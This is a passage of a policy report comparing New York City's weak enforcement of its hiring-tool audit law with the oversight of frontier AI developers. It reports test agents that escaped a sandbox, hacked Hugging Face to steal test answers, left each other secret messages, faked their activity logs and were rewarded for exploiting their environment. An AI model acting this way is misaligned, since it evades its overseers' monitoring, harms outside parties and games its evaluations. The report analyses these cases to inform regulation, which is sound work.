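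The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. To test whether complaints would reach it, they called the city's 311 line and raised problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it was about. The city didn't record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools, so a low number of recorded complaints is poor evidence that few people tried to complain.

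The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. A closer look might rule some of these out, but even if it ruled out half, the department would still have missed most of the rest.

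The department could have sought help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which had advised on the rules, but it didn't consult the office when deciding whether companies had broken them. It also didn't use its own formal enforcement workbook.

The companies in the review came from lists published by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. All of them had posted an audit, so the review couldn't have caught an employer that posted nothing. The comptroller's staff looked further by searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and employers that the law might cover. The department didn't routinely follow such leads.

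Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would gain customers from stricter enforcement. But their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings, and the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking and training, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of the technology office's expertise. It also said it would interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

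The department's refusals matter more for null compliance. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate fully the potential violations that the comptroller had found, though it might review some of them. It cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is true, but a department that waits for complaints, and receives few of the complaints people make, wouldn't have such evidence even if violations were common.

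### Whether the department may look without a complaint

Sources disagree about whether the department can investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that Local Law 144 gives the department no proactive powers to investigate or demand records, and *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (2025) likewise states that the department can't start an investigation itself. Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it.

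The department's behaviour supports Timko and Schmidt's argument. It reviewed 32 companies it had found in published research and cited a lack of resources when it refused to do more. Its commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), though the alert describes this power mainly in connection with consumer protection. An employer might still argue that the power does not extend to Local Law 144, and a sentence in the statute expressly granting it would prevent that argument.

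### The odds that a complaint leads anywhere

If 25% of complaints reach the department and it recognises one problem in 17, as in the comptroller's two tests, a complaint has roughly a 1.5% chance (0.25 × 1/17) of exposing a violation.

| Situation | Complaints that reach the department | Problems it recognises | Chance that a complaint exposes the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the audit | 25% | 6% | 1.5% |
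| It fixes the call routing only | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| It fixes its reviews only | 25% | 100% | 25% |

This estimate is only illustrative, because its two figures come from different samples. The 25% comes from test calls, and the one in 17 comes from a desk review of audits that companies had already posted. Reviewers probably notice a missing audit more easily than flawed data in a posted one, but they then have to prove that the employer was required to have an audit. The estimate also assumes that the department's one finding was among the auditors' 17.

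More callers would make it more likely that a complaint gets through. If three people complained about the same employer, each with an independent 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The overall figure would rise to about 3.4%.

But somebody has to complain first, and the law gives candidates little help or reason to do so. Workers can see when their sick pay is missing, but an applicant rejected by software may never know that the employer used any. The department wants a complaint to name the tool, but the law doesn't require a published audit to name it. Local Law 144 also gives candidates no right to sue over a missing audit, and its penalties go to the city, so a successful complaint brings an applicant no money.

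The department can evidently handle many cases when people know that someone has wronged them, and its record under other laws suggests how much this knowledge matters. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* reports that in 2025 the department received 2,494 complaints about worker protection, including 525 about paid time off. It opened 477 investigations and secured over $44 million in restitution for workers.

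### What it costs to ignore the law

Suppose an employer uses a covered tool for 250 working days without an audit. At $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each later one, the maximum fine is $500 + 249 × $1,500 = $374,000. If an audit costs $20,000 (an assumed price), an employer that thinks only about money will comply when:

chance of a fine × $374,000 > $20,000

The chance of detection therefore has to exceed 20,000 ÷ 374,000, or about 5.3%. If it is only 1.5%, ignoring the law costs about $5,500 on average, and the employer saves $14,500 by skipping the audit. The city could close this gap by making detection about 3.6 times as likely or by raising the maximum fine to about $1.36 million.

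On paper, better detection and a larger fine would deter employers equally well, but better detection is more practical. The department can improve its call routing and reviews without new legislation, whereas only the council can raise the fine. A very large fine that is rarely imposed would also fall on a few unlucky employers and might ruin a small one. The fine is already almost 19 times the assumed cost of an audit.

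But this depends on how the department counts violations. *Null Compliance* notes that the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per system, per applicant or per job posting. Even if each day counts as one violation, the department has to prove how long the employer used the tool, and it may settle for much less than the maximum.

| How the department sets the fine | Total | Chance of a fine at which a $20,000 audit pays |
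|---|---|---|
| One day, first violation | $500 | Never |
| 250 days at $500 | $125,000 | 16% |
| $500, then 249 days at $1,500 | $374,000 | 5.3% |
| 365 days at $1,500 | $547,500 | 3.7% |

An "education-first" department that sends a warning and then fines the employer for a single day falls in the top row, where the audit costs more than the fine even if the department catches every violation. So the department needs to routinely seek penalties for the whole period of unlawful use, at least from employers that ignore a warning.

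The calculation also leaves out the cost of publishing a bad result. In 2023 a tutoring company, iTutorGroup, agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. New York's audits don't cover age, but the settlement shows roughly what such a case can cost. If publishing a low ratio added a 10% chance of a bill that size, it would add $36,500 to the average cost of complying, raising it from $20,000 to $56,500. The chance of a fine would then have to exceed 15% for complying to be cheaper. The employers with the worst ratios therefore have the most to gain from not publishing.

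One possible remedy is a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability based on what they publish. It would remove much of the reason to hide an audit, but would also weaken one of the few ways a bad ratio could help a rejected applicant. A compromise might protect the employer for a few months while it repairs or replaces the tool. New York City couldn't offer this alone, because it can't stop people from suing under federal law. A federal agency has probably become less likely to bring a case in 2026, since the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is preparing to withdraw its guidelines on unequal results, but private lawsuits remain possible.

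### A stronger department in 2026

The department now has more money and a more aggressive leader. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over around the start of 2026. In May, he told the council that the department had a budget of about $78.5 million and authority to employ 561 people, the most in its history (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). Only 409 of those posts were filled. The department will get 181 new posts by the 2029 fiscal year, with the first 77 going to major new laws.

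The department also has a new research and analytics division under Sam Krinsky. According to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*, the division's purpose is to strengthen wage and hour enforcement, and it helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. People who can find underpayments in a delivery company's records could probably also check an impact ratio, but the department would have to assign them that work.

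Levine has shown interest in AI. In the autumn he set out a strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to a photo caption in The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale counts algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them.

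There appears to be no public record of a fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 as of early December 2026. In testimony, Levine named more than a dozen companies that the department had pursued for offences such as unpaid wages, junk fees and deceptive sales, but didn't identify any of the cases as being about hiring software. The 2025 worker protection figures have no separate line for the law either. These gaps don't rule out enforcement, since another part of the department may handle these complaints, and the comptroller did find some enforcement activity, though it was rare and poorly documented.

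New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study covers which tools employers use and how much weight they give them, it could help supply the total the Cornell researchers lacked.

The department could also get that total itself. It could pick 100 large employers at random and require each to list the software that scores, ranks or rejects applicants, explain how recruiters use the results, and hand over its latest audit. Suppose 40 of them had a covered tool and 30 of those had not posted an audit. The violation rate would be 75%, and given the small sample, the true rate would probably lie between about 62% and 88%. That is a much narrower range than the students' results give, since those fit any violation rate from zero to 95%.

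Random checks would also deter violations, and they don't depend on complaints. If the city had 2,000 large employers and the department checked 110 of them each year, each employer would face a 5.5% chance of a check, just above the 5.3% at which a $20,000 audit pays for itself. The department's 13 worker protection investigators opened an average of 37 investigations each in 2025, so at that rate 110 checks would occupy about three investigators for a year. The checks would probably take longer than those investigations, because it is harder to establish how a recruiter uses a score than whether a worker received sick pay.

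## How frontier AI oversight has fared so far

New York City doesn't know which employers must have an audit. A government that oversees frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can identify the companies involved more easily, because only a few can afford to train such a model. The three main laws that cover these companies, or soon will, are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act. The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked another company. State officials concluded that SB 53, then in its seventh month, didn't require OpenAI to report the incident.

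### What the three laws require

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations for the strictest duties |
| Annual revenue | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | Over $500 million for the fullest duties | No threshold |
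| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
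| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it will prevent catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). The developer decides what the framework says. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. A developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a shorter report on each new model and report serious incidents.

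The RAISE Act began as a different kind of law, but New York replaced much of its text with that of California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York's main addition is an office that can write rules. An early draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the legislature removed this power. California's technology department can only recommend changes. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

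The AI Act gives its enforcer, the European Commission, much more power. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and restrict it or take it off the European market. Neither American state's law grants a comparable power to examine a model.

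The Trump administration opposes state laws of this kind. The National Law Review points out that the president signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The department would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the states. Mission Local reported in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

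California's emergency office may also accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. New York's office will be able to do the same, according to Davis Polk.

### Compute as a test of coverage

A threshold in training operations avoids the worst problem of Local Law 144's definition, which depends on how each employer weighs a score. A model's training compute is the same whoever uses it, and the developer can work it out. A common rule of thumb is

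training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. That is nine times the EU's threshold but just under California's. California also counts later training, such as fine-tuning, so another 10^25 operations of it would bring the model to the line.

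Compute, however, only approximates what a model can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched by one trained with 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. California's law would cover neither of the later models, and the second would only just exceed Europe's threshold.

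The revenue test makes some sense because it spares universities and start-ups the heaviest paperwork. Before adopting California's version, New York combined the compute threshold with a training cost of over $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Unlike a revenue test, a cost test would cover a well-funded company that has no sales yet.

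These thresholds have caused few visible problems so far. Nobody seriously doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are large developers. The disputes have been about which of their activities the laws cover.

### An attack that California didn't have to hear about

In the test, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking and asked its models to attack software inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. Agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) found a previously unknown flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing.

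SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which must fall into one of four categories:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed
- a catastrophic risk comes about
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk

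New York and Illinois use the same definition. The first three categories require harm that didn't happen here, so only the fourth could apply.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the conditions of the fourth category soon after the attack. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI, though nobody outside the company then knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evaluation condition was arguably met too, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not whether models would deceive it. The last condition looked hardest to meet, because a break-in that hurt nobody and cost little falls far short of 50 deaths.

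At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold". More evidence of deception came out later that month, when METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI let in to investigate, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is fairly plainly an attempt to get around monitoring, so the case that the attack met the first condition now looks much stronger than it did in July. The state could still argue that it didn't meet the last condition. Its emergency office told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

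Arnold and Llerena object mainly that the definition is circular. Officials need details to judge whether an incident involved deception or showed higher risk, but the developer has to provide those details only if it did. The same problem arises when an employer decides for itself that Local Law 144 doesn't cover its hiring tool. Arnold and Llerena would require a short report for anything unexpected that shows a dangerous ability or a security failure, and keep the narrow definition for more burdensome disclosures. That seems right for a law whose reports contain little more than a date and a summary, although it would produce many more reports to read.

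Some Californians blame SB 53's narrowness on Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He may be right about the text, but he was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company asked the state after the attack to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards".

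### The European research exemption

The EU has a similar argument over internal testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because of its research exemption. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market, which on a plain reading includes tests of unreleased models.

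There are at least three replies to the argument that the Act exempts testing before a model is sold. First, the same provision doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. But the Act seems to mean planned real-world trials, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test out of the real world. Second, the exemption is weaker for any model in the test that its developer was already selling in Europe. Third, and probably strongest, the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before the sale were exempt. A developer could answer that the duty begins only once a model is on the market, and then covers how the model was built. No court has settled the question.

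The answer matters beyond this case because companies tend to use their strongest models internally before releasing them. If the exemption holds, a European regulator could inspect the weaker models on sale but would have no say over the stronger ones used internally. SB 53 does cover internal use, through the risk summaries that large developers send to the state. But the law requires a summary of "any assessment", and Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by an assessment gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments unless the law sets a minimum.

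### Getting information from the developers

Most of what the public learned about the attack in its first weeks came from the two companies involved. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research added a good deal, but OpenAI limited its scope. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Similarly, New York City's task force could see only the systems that officials chose to show it.

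OpenAI volunteered some embarrassing facts, which suggests it was not being purely defensive. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got a positive reward. But regulators can't count on the next company being as open. Arnold and Llerena point out that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to the companies that offer it than to those that don't.

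Officials with the power to compel answers acted later. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on 30 September, 71 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In October the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

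The European Commission used a gentler method first. In October, its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had got onto the internet and broken into other organisations, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed incidents of its own that summer. On 6 December, Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

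California's investigation of OpenAI, which included the subpoena, led to the most useful number so far. Bonta sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. If so, it disclosed at most about 34% of them. The figures are Bonta's, and no court has tested them. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to leave some incidents out, if they were trivial or would have revealed a flaw that others could exploit. But nobody has a comparable total for New York's employers, and California needed an investigation to get this one.

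Information also has to reach someone who can use it. California's emergency office receives developers' reports confidentially, and its reports to the legislature must leave out trade secrets and anything that could weaken cybersecurity or national security. This is sensible for some details, but legislators may learn little about a particular company as a result. Arnold and Llerena criticize some state laws for going further and restricting agencies from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government is more likely to have the expertise to act on it.

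California has a staffing problem because it clearly has to recruit from the same small group as the AI companies it oversees. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, reports that one of its contributors went on to join California's emergency office, one went to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. Three people are too few to draw conclusions about the market as a whole.

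### Measuring capability by perplexity

None of the three laws limits how capable a model may be. In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on such limits and raise them only once they can show that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next, then:

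perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because it measures a model's general grasp of text in one number, which a checker can calculate in an afternoon. Like Local Law 144's impact ratio, it is also simple enough for outsiders to understand. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

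A developer could double its model's measured perplexity, say from 4 to 8, by halving the probability the model gives each correct token, then reverse the change after the test. Honest developers can also get different numbers for models that predict equally well. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1/4, but one treats it as a single token and the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/2 each. The first has a perplexity of 4 on that word and the second has 2.

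A regulator could reduce the first problem by testing the model itself instead of accepting the developer's figure, and fix the second by counting characters instead of tokens. Kaplan's other objection is harder to answer. He argued that a perplexity limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so developers could comply with the limit while the ability it was meant to restrain kept growing.

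Both companies would prefer a measure on which their own models are comfortably placed, but Kaplan's argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. New York's impact ratios can likewise miss the disparities that matter most. A perplexity figure would be more useful alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities than used alone as a limit.

### Whether developers follow their own frameworks

Null compliance is a smaller problem for SB 53's published documents than for bias audits. The companies that must publish a framework are known, so a missing one is a violation. It is harder to tell whether a company follows its framework. No systematic study of this appears to exist, and the best evidence is a set of disputes over OpenAI, two of them raised by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

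| Date in 2026 | Complaint | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | It released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework requires at "high" cybersecurity risk | It disputes that it broke the law |
| July | The models in the Hugging Face attack had reached "critical", the framework's highest danger level | It gave no direct answer to the question |
| September | It released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised | No public answer established |

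The February complaint shows the weakness of requiring a company to follow its own rules. OpenAI's framework calls for extra protection against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research once the model reaches high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI released a model at that level without that protection. To decide who is right, a court would have to interpret a document OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI has the best claim to know what it meant. The employers Edelman studied had a similar advantage when they helped define what the civil rights laws required.

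In July, Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI whether the attacking models had met the "critical" standard. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented but didn't answer. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models had met it on a plain reading of the framework, because they had chained together several unknown flaws over a weekend without help. If he is right, OpenAI should have had stronger safeguards in place before it went further.

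*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the September complaint, which is the easiest to check. OpenAI had committed to publishing assessments of risks such as loss of control, so the check is whether it published them. Unlike a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards, an unambiguous promise to publish a named document by a fixed date gives a regulator something to enforce.

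Developers can also change their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and explain the change, so a company could comply with SB 53 while promising less each year. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from earlier commitments.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She was criticizing the law's gaps, not reporting on an inspection, but as chair she would presumably know if the state had checked. The state has since passed two laws on auditors, but Moses notes that neither requires a developer to hire one.

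### An older law and a small fine

Bonta's suit relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by the whole community. Both are much older than SB 53. He argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety practices and put the public at risk. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the company's reply that every major lab faces the same problem and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first claim may be true, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents too, but it is a weak defence.

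The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. It could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices and wants a court order requiring it to change them, which probably matters more than the fine.

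SB 53's penalty is small for large AI developers. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue might lose $20 million by delaying a model until it had finished a promised assessment. Even if California were certain to catch the developer skipping the assessment, it would have to prove at least 20 violations, at $1 million each, for the fines to match that loss. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $300 million, so a 7% chance of paying it would be enough. This comparison leaves out lawsuits and bad publicity, which large developers may fear more than either fine. New York City has nearly the opposite problem, since its fines can be large but employers have little reason to expect one.

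### Which rules are too new to judge

The RAISE Act has no record yet, because developers don't have to comply until January 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models for only four months, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's handling of the two companies is therefore evidence of how quickly it asks questions, but not yet of whether it will use its power to inspect or restrict a model.

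Officials have applied SB 53's definition to a real attack and found that it didn't fit, which revealed a flaw in the law's drafting. It is too early to tell whether published frameworks make developers more careful. The state's first yearly summary of incident reports isn't due until 2027. Its criteria for voluntary auditors are due in May of that year, and its register of AI auditors doesn't start until 2029. The legislature may well have rewritten SB 53 by then, because on 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposed mandatory standards, outside testing and the power to order a shutdown.

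## Designing an oversight body for frontier AI

The changes California's governor has proposed would all need an office with the staff and legal authority to carry them out. New York City has a long record of such offices failing, but the city's best-documented law covers hiring software, and only some of its lessons apply to frontier developers.

### How far the New York comparison holds

Null compliance, the hardest problem in New York, mostly disappears with frontier developers because they are few, well known and rich enough to afford an audit. They also built their models themselves, so they can't blame a vendor for withholding the records.

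Other differences make oversight harder. Frontier systems change so often that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading developers. Some of the information an evaluator needs would also help a thief or an attacker. A company may also use a model internally for months before anyone outside knows it exists.

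| Failure in New York | At a frontier developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who has the duty | Much less likely | Only a few companies can train such models |
| The company lacks the records | Less likely | It trains and runs the model itself |
| The company decides that the law doesn't apply | About as likely | The dispute moves to which models and incidents count |
| Secrecy blocks access | More likely | Some of the secrets really are dangerous |
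| The test measures the wrong thing | More likely | Models change faster than rules |
| Violations go unseen because nobody complains | More likely | An internal model has no customers |
| The regulator knows less than the company | More likely | Both recruit from the same small group of experts |

An unfair hiring tool affects people every week, so evidence of harm could build up if anyone collected it. A frontier law, by contrast, aims to prevent disasters that may never happen, and a year without one could mean that the law worked or that the developers were lucky. The oversight body will therefore have to judge itself mainly by the quality of its checks.

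### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

The best-known plan from inside the industry is by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a US law with five elements, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

- developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents
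- government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control
- outside evaluators work within each company, with roughly the access of an employee
- a much more capable model has to wait before it can help build later ones
- further rules moderate how fast the whole industry advances

The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Local Law 144 provides no comparable power, and an employer can ignore the results of its own audit.

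The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which he estimates would delay it by about two weeks if the wait stayed in place. Both figures are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. The wait would also give an oversight body time to test the model before the developer relies on it.

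David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argued that a large lab with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that these costs don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right about any law that puts the same duties on everyone. But Amodei's rules are for frontier models, so a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices should be exempt unless legislators draft the threshold badly. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have the opposite worry, because people can download small models and customise them until few safeguards are left. A frontier oversight body would miss many of these customised models.

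A simpler reason for suspicion is that a leading company may well gain from rules that slow everyone down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential Anthropic draft, obtained by Politico, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. New York's council similarly weakened a broad law with the words "substantially assist". This is a good reason to keep Anthropic's lawyers out of drafting the definitions, but not to reject outside testing.

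Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to stay liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. Without these protections, a weak federal body could replace a stronger state one. It is not certain that a federal body of either kind will be created. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the administration to veto any AI regulation they pass.

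### Who decides which models count

Under Local Law 144, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool. A frontier AI law can avoid this by setting a fixed threshold, as California's does, or by letting the oversight body decide which developers to cover.

A fixed threshold is predictable, but it goes out of date as training methods improve. Brundage and colleagues instead count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition stays current, but somebody has to measure how far behind each system is, and the result can depend on the benchmark.

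Letting officials choose which developers to cover is also a political risk, because an administration could add a company it dislikes or leave out one it favours. The law can limit that risk by automatically covering every developer above a compute threshold. The body could then add others only if it published its reasons, and a court could overrule its decisions.

The oversight body would do better to list companies than individual models. A listed developer would report every model above a low minimum, including any it considers exempt, and explain why it considers them exempt. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes penalising a developer that says a model isn't covered and later finds that it is. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model can do harm without leaving the company.

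### Access, and the cost of refusing it

New York's task force could request records but not compel their release. Outside evaluators at AI companies now get far more access, but still largely because the companies agree to give it.

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools to six people from METR, the research group that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI chose them well but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic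 can revoke any authority METR has, which seems right as long as no law requires the access.

Nuclear power regulation is a useful precedent for making access a legal duty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s. Its rules require operators to give inspectors office space and immediate access to the site on the same terms as regular employees. They also forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector has arrived. The inspectors work for the government, so a plant's owner can't dismiss them over a bad report.

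A developer could reply that every extra person with access is another way for a model or an attack method to leak. This is a serious objection because a model's weights, unlike a reactor, can be copied by a thief. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If evaluators use company computers, they also don't have to take copies away.

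The law still needs a consequence for refusal, and a fine may not worry a company with billions in revenue. A waiting period would be a better consequence if it began only once the body had every record on a list in the statute. With a 60-day wait, a developer that takes 30 days to produce the records can't use its model for 90 days. Unlike New York City's delays over public records, this delay would hurt the party that caused it.

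Officials could abuse this rule by always asking for one more document. The law should therefore list the required documents in advance and give the body perhaps five days to identify any that are missing, after which the clock starts anyway.

### Who writes the tests

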